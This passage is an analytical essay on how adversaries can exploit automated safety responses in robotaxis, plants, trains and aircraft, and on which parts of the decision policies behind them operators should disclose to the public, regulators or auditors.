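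This argument assumes that pedestrians know the odds and respond to them. To anyone watching traffic, cars with a one-in-a-million chance of not stopping would look as if they always stopped. The company could announce the policy, but people who did not believe the announcement would keep stepping out. The chance would have to be much higher for people to notice it on the street.

Many people in the road are also not trying to exploit the car's braking. They may be children, or people who are drunk, confused or have fallen. If a fleet met such people 100,000 times a year, a one-in-1,000 chance of not braking would mean hitting about 100 of them a year. The policy would endanger people who had done nothing wrong in order to discourage others from delaying the car by a few seconds. It would be no better on Mission Street, where the car would have to drive at a man standing in front of it while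 carrying a passenger who had not agreed to this.

Such a policy would also be hard to reconcile with the draft UN rule against causing collisions and with Britain's proposal that self-driving vehicles behave predictably. If a company had programmed in a chance of collision, it would struggle to argue that a resulting crash was an accident.

A milder policy would randomise only behaviour that leaves the car room to brake, such as how long it waits at a crossing before creeping forward. A pedestrian on the kerb could not be sure of going first. But the car would still stop for anyone who stepped out, so the policy would discourage hesitant pedestrians more than determined ones. It would also make it harder for cyclists and other drivers to predict what the car would do.

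### Random checks and random safety responses

Random emergency stops have a similar problem. Take the plant manager who loses 1 for a needless shutdown and 1,000 for a missed danger, and suppose the plant ignores a fraction r of all alarms at random. With F false alarms and R real ones, the total loss is

(1 − r) × F + 1,000 × r × R

Increasing r lowers the total only if false alarms outnumber real ones by more than 1,000 to one. In that case the manager should ignore every alarm of that kind. Otherwise the manager should ignore none of them. Ignoring some alarms at random is never better than both of these fixed choices, unless it changes how many false alarms the saboteur causes.

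Random behaviour could protect a system by discouraging saboteurs, but only if a failed attempt has serious consequences for the saboteur. If a saboteur can keep trying without consequences and the plant randomly ignores one alarm in ten, causing a shutdown takes an average of 1.11 attempts, and the plant also ignores one real danger in ten.

Patrols are scarce in a way that brakes and shutdown valves are not. A defender with one patrol and two sites has to leave one site unguarded, and randomness only determines which one. A car can brake for everyone who steps in front of it, so randomly choosing not to brake gives up protection that the car could have provided.

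Inspections, checks and schedules are usually more like patrols, since a railway cannot inspect every carriage each day and an engineer cannot investigate every odd reading. Operators can randomise which equipment they inspect, when they compare a sensor with an independent instrument and which routine maintenance records they audit. This makes tampering harder to hide, while trains and cars still respond the same way every time a person steps in front of them.

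Random checks can also add to a standard level of protection. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (Kantor and Roberts, 2025) gives the example of a stadium that has an average of 8 seconds to screen each visitor. A quick method takes 6 seconds and finds 75% of prohibited items, while a stricter one takes 10 seconds and finds 95%. Using the stricter method on a random half of visitors takes 8 seconds on average and finds 85%, so the share missed falls from 25% to 15%, and every visitor still gets at least the quick check. The selection has to be random and out of visitors' control, because an attacker who could choose a lane would pick one that used the quick method.

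### Harder tests and disputed outcomes

Even well-designed randomness makes a system harder to oversee. To be 95% confident that a random response fails at most once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 successful runs in a row for each situation that matters. A limit of one in a million takes about three million.

Certification can be expensive for the same reason. Kantor and Roberts report that, under American rules for security equipment, each new combination of screening settings must be tested as if it were a new program. They suggest storing the raw sensor data from one round of tests so that a laboratory can try other combinations on the same data. This would work for screening equipment that only analyses what it records, but less well for a car or a plant, whose response changes what its sensors record next.

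Random checks also make disputes harder to settle. If a check misses an attacker, the operator has to explain why it examined someone else, and saying that the choice was random may not satisfy a court or the victims. Some of the security directors in Kantor and Roberts's study feared that they could not defend random methods after a failure. This fear may help to explain why only 17% of the experts surveyed had any experience of random extra bag checks, although most rated them as important, feasible and sustainable.

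Random selection treats similar people differently by design, though a true draw gives everyone the same chance of being picked. Staff may not carry out the draw faithfully. One director told Kantor and Roberts that a system meant to pick screening lanes at random often became a simple rotation. Another said that picking people at fixed intervals seemed to lead to unintentional profiling. When employees skip people who look harmless, the process becomes less fair and easier to predict. Automating the draw avoids some of these problems, but outsiders then need a way to confirm that the operator followed it.

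Randomness also leaves gaps. Kantor and Roberts describe a federal recommendation that employers recheck a random 10% of their staff each year. After ten years, about 35% of the staff would not have been checked, because the draw picks some people more than once. The agency that made the recommendation had inferred that everyone would be. An employer could close the gap by checking the whole staff in a shuffled order, one tenth each year, but anyone checked in the first year would then know that they wouldn't be checked again for the next nine.

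## How can false triggers be made costly or harmless?

Operators often keep a fail-safe response even when they know that people abuse it, and usually they are right to. Suppose a fraction p of triggers is genuine, ignoring a genuine one costs H, and stopping costs S each time. Stopping is the better policy as long as

p × H > S

With the plant manager's figures of H = 1,000 and S = 1, this holds as long as at least one trigger in a thousand is genuine. If a plant faces one real danger every ten years, a saboteur could force about 100 needless shutdowns a year, or two a week, before the manager would do better to ignore the alarm. At that rate, ten years of needless shutdowns would cost about as much as the accident they were meant to prevent.

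Instead of ignoring triggers, an operator can check whether they are genuine, make the response less harmful, or deter people from sending false ones. But each of these measures changes the decision policy, and an adversary can learn the new policy too.

Airline crews already face the stop-or-ignore choice. According to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing, pilots who get repeated terrain warnings because of spoofing can either ignore them or carry out the mandatory evasive manoeuvre. One pilot told CNN's Hunt, in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, that crews sometimes switch the warnings off. A false position can also prevent a warning that the crew needs, according to the international pilots' federation, IFALPA (2025).

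### What a check has to achieve

Any check that can block a false trigger can also block a genuine one. Suppose a plant gets 100 false triggers for every genuine one, and missing a genuine trigger does as much harm as 1,000 needless stops. A check that rejects 90% of the false triggers prevents 90 needless stops. If it also rejects 1% of genuine triggers, the expected harm is equivalent to about 10 needless stops, so the check is worth having. If it rejects 10% of them, the expected harm is equivalent to about 100 needless stops, and the plant is better off without the check.

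With only five false triggers for every genuine one, even the better check loses more than it saves. Operators of a plant that is seldom attacked should therefore be reluctant to install anything that can block a shutdown.

### Authenticated commands

A forged stop signal works when the receiver cannot tell who sent it. *Signing* attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiver checks that code before acting. Unlike encryption, signing does not hide the message.

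Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but many plants still don't use them. CISA interviewed operators to find out why, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the answers. Upgrading a component could cost as much as the original. Many operators also assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. Speed was another worry, because one standard requires certain protection messages to arrive within 3 milliseconds, and older devices may be too slow to handle signatures in that time.

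Operators were also afraid that a receiver would discard a critical safety message because a certificate, the digital document that links a key to its owner, had expired. Official guidance hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recommends products that "fail loudly" when this happens but let critical processes continue. That is sensible when a missed danger does far more harm than a needless stop, but an adversary may try to exploit this known exception instead of forging a signature. With a stricter receiver, anyone who could invalidate a certificate could block a genuine alarm.

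Signing radio stop signals would prevent an outsider from halting Polish trains with a forged signal, but a railway employee could still misuse a working radio, because a signature verifies who sent a message and not whether the message is true.

### Agreement between sensors

An operator can also require several sensors to agree. Suppose an attack fools each sensor 10% of the time, each sensor misses a real danger 1% of the time, and these errors are independent.

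| Rule for stopping | Chance that the attack causes a stop | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports danger | 19% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors report danger | 1% | 2% |
| Two of three sensors report danger | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring both sensors to agree before stopping prevents most false stops, but it leaves a 2% chance of missing a real danger. If each missed danger counts as a loss of 1,000, that is an expected loss of 20. Requiring any two of three sensors to agree protects almost as well against the attack and misses far fewer dangers.

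These figures hold only if the sensors are fooled independently of one another. If any fake that fools one sensor fools them all, the attack succeeds 10% of the time under every rule, so the extra sensors give no protection against it.

Airliners show how hard independence is to achieve, because one satellite receiver feeds many instruments. Murphy (2026) explains in *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation, that some aircraft systems compare satellite data with data from other sensors, but engineers designed these comparisons to catch failed signals. Their effectiveness against spoofing is unquantified. Many aircraft functions use the satellite time and date without any such comparison.

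A car's motion sensors are a better check on its satellite receiver, since a forged satellite signal does not change how they measure movement. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared the distance a car had travelled according to each source. Their method is meant to catch spoofing that shifts the position gradually, so that each reading looks plausible on its own. It beat the other models they tested on two of three sets of real driving data, with F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.)

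Such scores are a poor guide to how a detector will perform on an ordinary road, where spoofing is rare. If a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of trips and an adversary spoofs one trip in 10,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every attack. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) adds that single-antenna checks raise many false alarms in dense cities, and that a sophisticated false route can match the car's real movements.

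The operator also has to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. If the car stops, an attacker who wants it to stop has to fool only one sensor, as in the first row of the table. If the car trusts whichever sensor is hardest to fool, the attacker knows which one to target.

### Tests of physical plausibility

A plausibility test compares readings with what physics allows. For example, the water level in a tank should rise if more water flows in than out. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of rules like this on a water-treatment testbed, in which the rules flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. They missed changes small enough to pass for normal noise and attacks on stages without meters.

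Learned models seem to do much better. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports a method that caught 93% of attack data (its recall), and 92% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The method detected 83% of slow manipulations on a water-treatment testbed.

There is good reason to doubt such figures would hold in a working plant. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real sodium test facility, adding the same kinds of simulated tampering to both. Blakely allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds.

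At the second of four severity levels, the best neural detector flagged at least 79% of the tampered readings for three of the seven kinds of tampering on the simulator. On the real facility's data, no neural detector flagged more than 12% for any kind. Older statistical methods did better on the real data. For seven of the nine kinds tried, at least one of these methods flagged every tampered reading, though it may not have been the same method each time.

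No detector caught replayed readings on either system at that alarm rate. Physical watermarking can expose a replay, but none of these detectors used it.

Blakely also found that a change detector did no better than chance at detecting a constant offset. It scored a frozen sensor as less anomalous than a healthy one, because a frozen reading never jumps. A detector that compares levels separated frozen readings from normal ones perfectly. Operators should therefore choose detectors that measure different quantities, because several change detectors would probably miss the same errors.

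Blakely's tampering did not adapt to the detectors, so a skilled attacker could do better than these results suggest. Three false alarms a day may be tolerable if an engineer looks at each one, but if each alarm shut the plant down, there would be about 1,000 shutdowns a year. A saboteur could then also cause a shutdown by tampering crudely enough to set off an alarm.

### When the bar is too high

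In 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software held back emergency braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

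The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second. A car at 43 miles per hour travels about 19 metres in one second. The operator, who was supposed to be the main safeguard, had been looking down until about a second before the collision.

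The crash had other causes besides the delay. By the time the software detected the emergency, the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent the collision, although braking immediately could have reduced the impact speed. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a crash, and to keep its record of an object's movements after reclassifying the object.

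The Uber case shows the danger of delaying a response to check the trigger. When a second matters, a car should start braking while it checks and release the brakes if the hazard is false. An adversary who fakes a hazard would then cause a brief slowdown instead of a full stop.

### Making the response cheaper

A milder response reduces the harm from each false trigger without making the system ignore more real triggers. If that harm, S, falls from 1 to 0.1, an adversary needs ten times as many false triggers to do the same damage. But the milder response must still deal with the real danger, and slowing a train isn't enough when there is an obstacle on the track.

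Robotaxi companies already use one graded response. Several told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that a car typically pulls over if it cannot reach its remote staff in time. The report notes that this assumes the car can pull over without their help.

A graded response can also last too long. If a slowdown does a tenth as much damage per hour as a stop, but an adversary can make it last 20 times as long, it does twice as much damage in total. Aviation has a mild version of this problem. Air traffic controllers leave larger gaps between aircraft that have met interference, and some of those aircraft then have to take longer routes across the Atlantic.

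Quick recovery limits such losses. Murphy's data cover 305,510 flights by Boeing aircraft with interference monitors, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30% of the flights had symptoms of interference, and 92% of those recovered before landing. The recovery rate was only 77% for errors in the date or time. According to a workgroup paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the terrain-warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even once the satellite signal returns. Recovery therefore has to include clearing the false data.

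An operator can also limit how many units respond at once, but only when the response is not urgent, so emergency braking should not be limited this way. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Some robotaxis blocked others, and an analysis from Stanford CIS suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to depots in waves.

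Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. An automatic rule could do this faster than managers can. But if the rule suspended service whenever a few cars stalled in one district, anyone who could stall those cars could shut down the whole service. Requiring more stalled cars would make the rule harder to exploit but allow a longer queue to build up.

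### Asking a person

Remote staff may recognise a false trigger that the software cannot, such as two men harassing a passenger. But waiting for someone to become free can take far longer than sending messages between the car and the staff. According to Markey's office, average message delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds each way at the companies that gave figures.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each request took a minute, those agents would need more than 21 minutes to answer 1,500 requests, even with no other work. When a similar backlog built up during the power cut, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

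The same event can both cause the requests and cut off the replies. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo has since introduced a triage system, which should help provided an adversary can't easily make a minor problem look urgent.

The outage information Waymo is now giving its cars should reduce the number of requests for help, but it also becomes part of the attack surface. A false outage report could make cars proceed where they would otherwise have asked.

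Remote staff can also give the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus in January 2026. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. No one was hurt. The car followed the agent's wrong answer, although companies later assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

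If staff wrongly clear 1% of real dangers and H is 1,000, the expected harm from confirmation equals about ten needless stops for each real danger, so confirmation is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that many. For the most serious hazards, a car could wait for a second person to agree before it moves. This would make wrong clearances rarer, but it would also lengthen the queue that an adversary might try to overload.

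### Deterrence and its limits

Deterrence works if the expected penalty exceeds the adversary's gain. Signed commands and cameras can both raise the chance of identifying the adversary, so a smaller penalty is enough.

Even visible enforcement may not stop false triggers that are cheap and anonymous to send. In Poland in 2023, more false signals stopped trains within days of the first arrests. Heavy penalties for false alarms could also make honest railway workers hesitate before reporting a real danger. Punishing only deliberate misuse reduces this risk but requires proof of intent.

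Deterrence is weakest against states. Hunt reports that militaries and affiliated groups cause much of the interference with satellite navigation, and an airline can do little to penalise them. Thirteen EU countries called for action in an open letter in June 2025, and a European action plan followed in March 2026. Even so, a researcher who tracks the interference told Hunt that it was still affecting around 900 flights a day.

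Recording can help even when it deters no one. Live maps of interference show crews where to expect false signals, so they can prepare other means of navigation.

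## What should be disclosed, and to whom?

Publishing maps of satellite interference is easy to justify, because crews benefit from them and the people sending the false signals learn nothing new. Publishing a decision policy is harder to justify, since the same document may contain both what the public needs and what a saboteur wants. But an operator can decide separately who sees each part of the policy, instead of publishing or withholding all of it.

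### The parts of a policy

| Part | What an overseer gains | What an attacker gains | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and limits | Can judge whether the owner chose the right aims | Very little | Everyone |
| Kinds of response | Neighbours and emergency services can plan for them | An idea of what an attack could cause | Everyone on a public road; for a plant, staff, regulators and emergency services |
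| Exact thresholds | Can check safety margins and effects on connected equipment | Knows how much false evidence is enough | Regulators and connected operators |
| Model and code | Can search for unwanted triggers | Can run the same search unobserved | Auditors, under security controls |
| Test results | Knows how often the system fails | Little from failure rates, a lot from the failing cases | Rates to everyone, cases to regulators |
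| Incidents | Can spot patterns across operators | Learns which methods worked | Counts and consequences to everyone, methods to regulators until a repair exists |
| Momentary random choices | Can check that the draw was fair | Knows where today's gap is | Nobody outside until the choice has expired |

The last column is a judgement, and some rows were harder to decide than others. Access to code is very valuable to both auditors and attackers because it makes unwanted triggers much quicker to find, as Wan and colleagues' search of driving planners showed. The two groups differ only in what they do with the triggers they find, so it makes sense to give code to people who have a duty to report them.

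Test results are easier to divide into public and confidential parts. Suppose a robotaxi company tests its car in 10,000 staged situations and the car stops needlessly in 300 of them. The public can use the 3% figure to compare companies, but a list of the 300 situations would help anyone who wanted to stop the cars. A regulator still needs the list, because a company could lower its failure rate by choosing easy situations.

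Incident counts are probably the most useful information that operators now withhold. A yearly total would let the public check Waymo's claim that cases like the one on Mission Street are rare, without helping would-be harassers.

Operators also have to consider what their disclosures reveal in combination. An incident report that includes the exact reading at which a plant shut down also reveals the plant's shutdown threshold.

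### Kerckhoffs's principle without a key

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern version, *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that a system should stay secure even if an adversary knows everything about it except the key. Designers can follow it without publishing anything, as long as they don't rely on a secret design, which may leak and takes a long time to replace.

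An exact shutdown threshold is a poor substitute for a cryptographic key. A good key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all (about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for a typical 128-bit key), its owner can change it quickly, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was. A whole-number threshold between 1 and 100 has only 100 possible values, and an attacker can halve the remaining range with each test. Changing the threshold may also mean retesting the neighbouring equipment.

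Some physical systems have better secrets. A railway that signs its stop signals has cryptographic keys, a random patrol has the day's draw, and a plant that uses physical watermarking has its latest random values. These secrets work well because the operator constantly replaces them.

A car that stops for pedestrians can't rely on a secret, because anyone in the road must be able to make it stop, including a small child. The principle is still a useful test for such a response. The designer should assume that the adversary knows about the response and ask whether the resulting harm is tolerable. If it isn't, hiding the response will not help much, because anyone can see it on the street.

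The American law professor Peter Swire argued in 2004 that secrecy tends to protect physical sites better than software. Someone attacking a site may discover a hidden defence too late, while someone attacking software can try repeatedly and share the results. By that reasoning, a plant gains more from keeping its defences secret than a robotaxi fleet does. The decoy files at the large Polish heat and power plant are a good example of a defence worth keeping secret.

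### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act counts AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III, point 2). Providers must register most high-risk systems in an EU database that is largely public, but those infrastructure systems go in national registers instead (European Commission, *Article 49*, text as amended to July 2026). The article does not specify whether the public may read the national registers.

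Article 49 also requires providers to register a listed system in the EU database if they have judged it not to be high-risk, with no exception for infrastructure. Read literally, this puts a grid's less dangerous AI systems on public record but not the more dangerous ones. That may be sensible for security, but it gives the public less information about the systems that could do the most harm.

People also have less right to an explanation. Article 86, in the European Commission's text, lets a person ask for the main reasons behind certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but not if the system falls under point 2. This probably matters less than it would for loans or benefits, because a grid controller rarely makes decisions about individuals, but it could still matter to a household that repeatedly loses power to automatic load shedding.

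Regulators get much more. Article 74, also in the European Commission's text, gives them full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and other tests have proved insufficient. They must keep what they obtain confidential. The article does not mention a trained model's weights, the numbers that largely determine how a learned policy responds, although regulators may be able to obtain them through other powers.

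Little of this applies yet to infrastructure. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set these later dates, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

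The same regulation narrows what counts as a safety component by specifying that AI intended solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient does not perform a safety function. The European Commission's examples of safety components include a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but not one that handles trouble tickets. This distinction is reasonable for accidental dangers, but an adversary can choose any system whose response causes an outage, whatever its provider intended it for. Most AI in cars and trains falls under separate laws for those sectors, and the EU plans to add similar requirements to those laws.

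Providers will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, a law firm's guide to the Act, lists "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as one such incident. If a saboteur forces a plant to shut down for an hour, the disruption is probably not irreversible, so this rule might not require the provider to report it.

### What the United States protects and publishes

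American law lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) withhold detailed information about energy infrastructure from public records requests if the information could help someone plan an attack. The protection covers engineering details, designs and known vulnerabilities, but not a site's location alone. People who need the information can apply for it and sign a confidentiality agreement. The protection lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it.

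Transport has a similar category, *sensitive security information*, which includes vulnerability assessments and the criteria for selecting passengers for screening. Only people with a need to know may see it. Congress has barred officials from using the label to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to avoid embarrassment. Under a 2006 law, information more than three years old becomes available on request unless it is still part of a current security plan or the government gives a written reason for keeping it secret.

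The main federal disclosure rule for driverless cars concerns crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives companies five days to report a crash if the automated system was active in the 30 seconds before it and someone died, went to hospital or was struck while outside a car. The same deadline applies if an airbag inflated or a vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000.

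NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that researchers need the written account to understand how a crash happened. In the group's January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans wanted companies to have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators, but this doesn't show that they want everything published.

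The objection is strong, because companies withhold these items to protect their business, not to protect the public from attackers. If an account did reveal an unrepaired trigger, NHTSA could remove that detail and publish the rest.

Under this order, an incident counts as a crash only if physical contact causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A company therefore has nothing to report if someone stands in front of its robotaxi for ten minutes without any contact. This omission fits the order's purpose, which was to find safety defects, but it leaves the United States without a national count of such obstructions, the most common way to exploit these cars.

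### Britain's records and exemptions

British government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) allows exemptions for national security and for details that would help people game a tool. Publishing nothing is a last resort, for cases where even a tool's existence must stay secret. Otherwise, departments should publish a less detailed record, for example by giving the type of data a tool uses instead of naming the datasets. If they leave a field blank, they should state the reason.

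Departments also have to avoid using commercial exemptions too broadly, since that would defeat the purpose of the records. Suppliers that want public contracts should expect some openness.

The standard covers little of this infrastructure. It binds central government and some public bodies, so private power companies and robotaxi operators do not have to publish anything. Tools that forecast demand on the energy grid or the railways are also likely to be exempt, because they do not make decisions about individuals. But the British method would suit infrastructure. An operator that had to give a specific reason for each omission, such as "withheld because it reveals a shutdown threshold", would find it harder to use that reason to withhold its accident rate.

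### Telling the maker before the public

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a researcher who finds a weakness in industrial equipment tells the maker first, either directly or through an agency such as CISA. The maker confirms the weakness and prepares a fix. Operators then receive the fix or advice on reducing the danger, usually at about the same time as the agency publishes a warning. Some operators of critical equipment may hear earlier.

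A deadline discourages the maker from delaying indefinitely. If a maker does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may disclose a weakness as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, even if no fix exists. When attackers are already using a weakness, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives the maker 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning.

Repairs often take longer than 45 days. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of weaknesses from researchers, found in 2017 that makers of control-room software took up to about 150 days on average to release a repair. Operators must then install it, which many plants can do only during planned maintenance.

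Equipment that many companies share can take far longer to fix. Neil Smith, one of the researchers credited with finding the weak radio link on American freight trains, said he had reported it to the government in 2012. When CISA published its warning 13 years later, there was still no replacement.

How long to keep a weakness secret depends partly on how likely someone else is to find it. Suppose that chance is 1% a month. Over a five-month repair, the chance is about 5%, which may well be worth accepting to avoid alerting every attacker at once. Over 13 years it is

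1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶ = 79%

By then, secrecy has probably failed, and operators who might have taken precautions still haven't been warned. When repairs are slow, a better compromise would be to publish a general warning but withhold the method.

Private disclosure to the maker works less well for a staged trigger, such as a person standing in front of a car, because there may be nothing to repair. The maker could still use the warning to limit the consequences, for example by preparing its remote staff.

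### Proving that an operator followed a secret rule

An operator that keeps its policy secret could change it after an accident and deny having done so. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes ways to prevent this without publishing the policy. The aim is *procedural regularity*, meaning that a decision-maker fixes its rule in advance and applies it in every case.

The basic tool is a *cryptographic commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A common way to make one uses a *hash function* H, which turns any file into a short number in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same result. The operator takes the policy file m and a long random number r, and publishes

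c = H(r, m)

Outsiders cannot work out the policy from the commitment c. If a court later orders the operator to hand over the policy file m and the random number r, an expert can recompute c and confirm that nobody has altered the file. The random number is needed because some secrets have few possible values. If the operator committed to a whole-number threshold between 1 and 100 without r, anyone could try all 100 values and see which one matched c.

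An operator can still refuse to open the envelope or lose what it needs to open it. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could then assume the worst, as American courts may when a party destroys evidence.

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, an operator can show that a statement is true without revealing why. The operator commits separately to its policy, to the sensor readings in one case and to the decision it made. It then proves that the policy, applied to those readings, gives that decision, without revealing any of the three. A regulator could use the same method to check that a fleet was running the approved software on the day of a crash. Kroll and colleagues mention American election officials who used updated voting software in place of the certified version, the kind of substitution this check would expose.

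Random draws need extra protection, because an operator can repeat a draw until it likes the result. Suppose a railway inspects ten of its 100 trains each month, and a manager wants one neglected train to avoid inspection. A single random draw picks that train 10% of the time. If the manager can secretly discard one draw that picks it and draw again, the chance falls to 1%.

To prevent this, the railway can commit to a secret number s before a trusted outsider publishes a random number b. A program then computes the draw from both numbers. The railway could not have chosen s to suit b, and nobody else can predict the draw without knowing s. After the inspections, the railway reveals s so anyone can repeat the calculation. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources of randomness, since people may distrust any single source. They cite the case of an employee of an American lottery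 association who was convicted of installing software on the computer that made the draw.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes a related method that prevents an organisation from backdating its commitments by using a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. The public could then check that secret records comply with secret rules.

None of these methods shows that a rule is a good one. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie outside the code. Similarly, a plant could prove that it had followed its threshold every time, even if that threshold was dangerously high. It could also prove that it had responded correctly to false readings, because a commitment preserves whatever the sensors recorded.

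### Limits for learned policies

Source code is especially uninformative for a learned policy because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, it shows the learning method but not the rule that emerged from the data. A developer therefore has to commit to the trained weights as well, though this only identifies the model and doesn't describe what it will do. A disclosure law also can't make a company reveal a trigger it has not found.

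Engineers can sometimes prove how a system with simple fixed rules will behave in every case. Shutdown logic that depends only on 20 on/off signals has 1,048,576 possible inputs, which a computer can check one by one. Nobody can check every image that a car's camera might capture, but a developer can still test a large sample or prove narrower properties, such as that a controller will never open a valve past a set limit, whatever the model recommends.

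If a system keeps learning, its rule may have changed by the time anyone examines it. A robotaxi company that releases new software every two weeks could commit to each of its 26 versions a year. The operator of a controller that adjusts itself after every decision would have to record every adjustment or let the controller learn only between approved versions.

The decision also has to be reproducible, so the operator must record everything that influenced it, including any random numbers. Even then, some chips add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so the results vary a little. These differences rarely change a decision, but they can cause an exact proof to fail.

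Proving every decision would also be impractical. If 3,000 cars each make ten decisions a second for ten hours a day, the fleet makes more than a billion decisions a day, and zero-knowledge proofs for a large neural network take much more computing than running the network. The company could instead commit to its logs as it goes and prove only the decisions that someone disputes.

### Publish everything, tell regulators or publish later?

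People who favour full publication argue that outsiders find faults that owners miss. Evidence from driving software supports them, since Wan and colleagues found vulnerabilities in planners whose code was public. Publication also pressures owners who would rather not pay for a repair.

But a public search for flaws helps only if the owner can fix them before someone exploits them. A software company may do that in weeks, whereas the Polish railway needs years to replace its radios. Volunteers are also more likely to study a famous driving system than the shutdown logic of one water plant, so a plant that publishes its settings might inform attackers and get little help in return.

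Disclosing the policy only to regulators and auditors avoids that danger. It especially suits exact thresholds and code, because experts can check these without help from the public. But oversight then depends on a few people being competent, independent and fully informed. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a collision. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. The value of a confidential report therefore depends on how well the regulator can check it against other evidence.

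Secrecy can also protect an operator from embarrassment. In 2020, staff at FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforces grid standards, decided to stop publishing even edited notices of penalties for breaking cybersecurity rules. They argued that the notices could help attackers choose targets. That is plausible until the utility fixes the problem. After that, secrecy mainly prevents customers from learning that their utility broke the rules. Regulators could publish the name and the penalty after confirming the repair, and still withhold the technical details.

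There is a good case for delayed publication wherever information loses its value to attackers over time. Yesterday's patrol schedule is harmless if today's is drawn independently, and an old driving policy is less useful to them once the fleet has replaced it. Commitments make the delay easier to accept because they prevent the operator from changing the record before it is published.

A three-year limit on secrecy would reveal nothing useful about a car whose software had since changed 78 times, but it might expose a plant that still used the same settings. For thresholds and code, the limit should therefore run from the date the operator replaces them. An operator could then keep a bad setting secret by never changing it, so the regulator needs the power to inspect the setting at any time and order a change.
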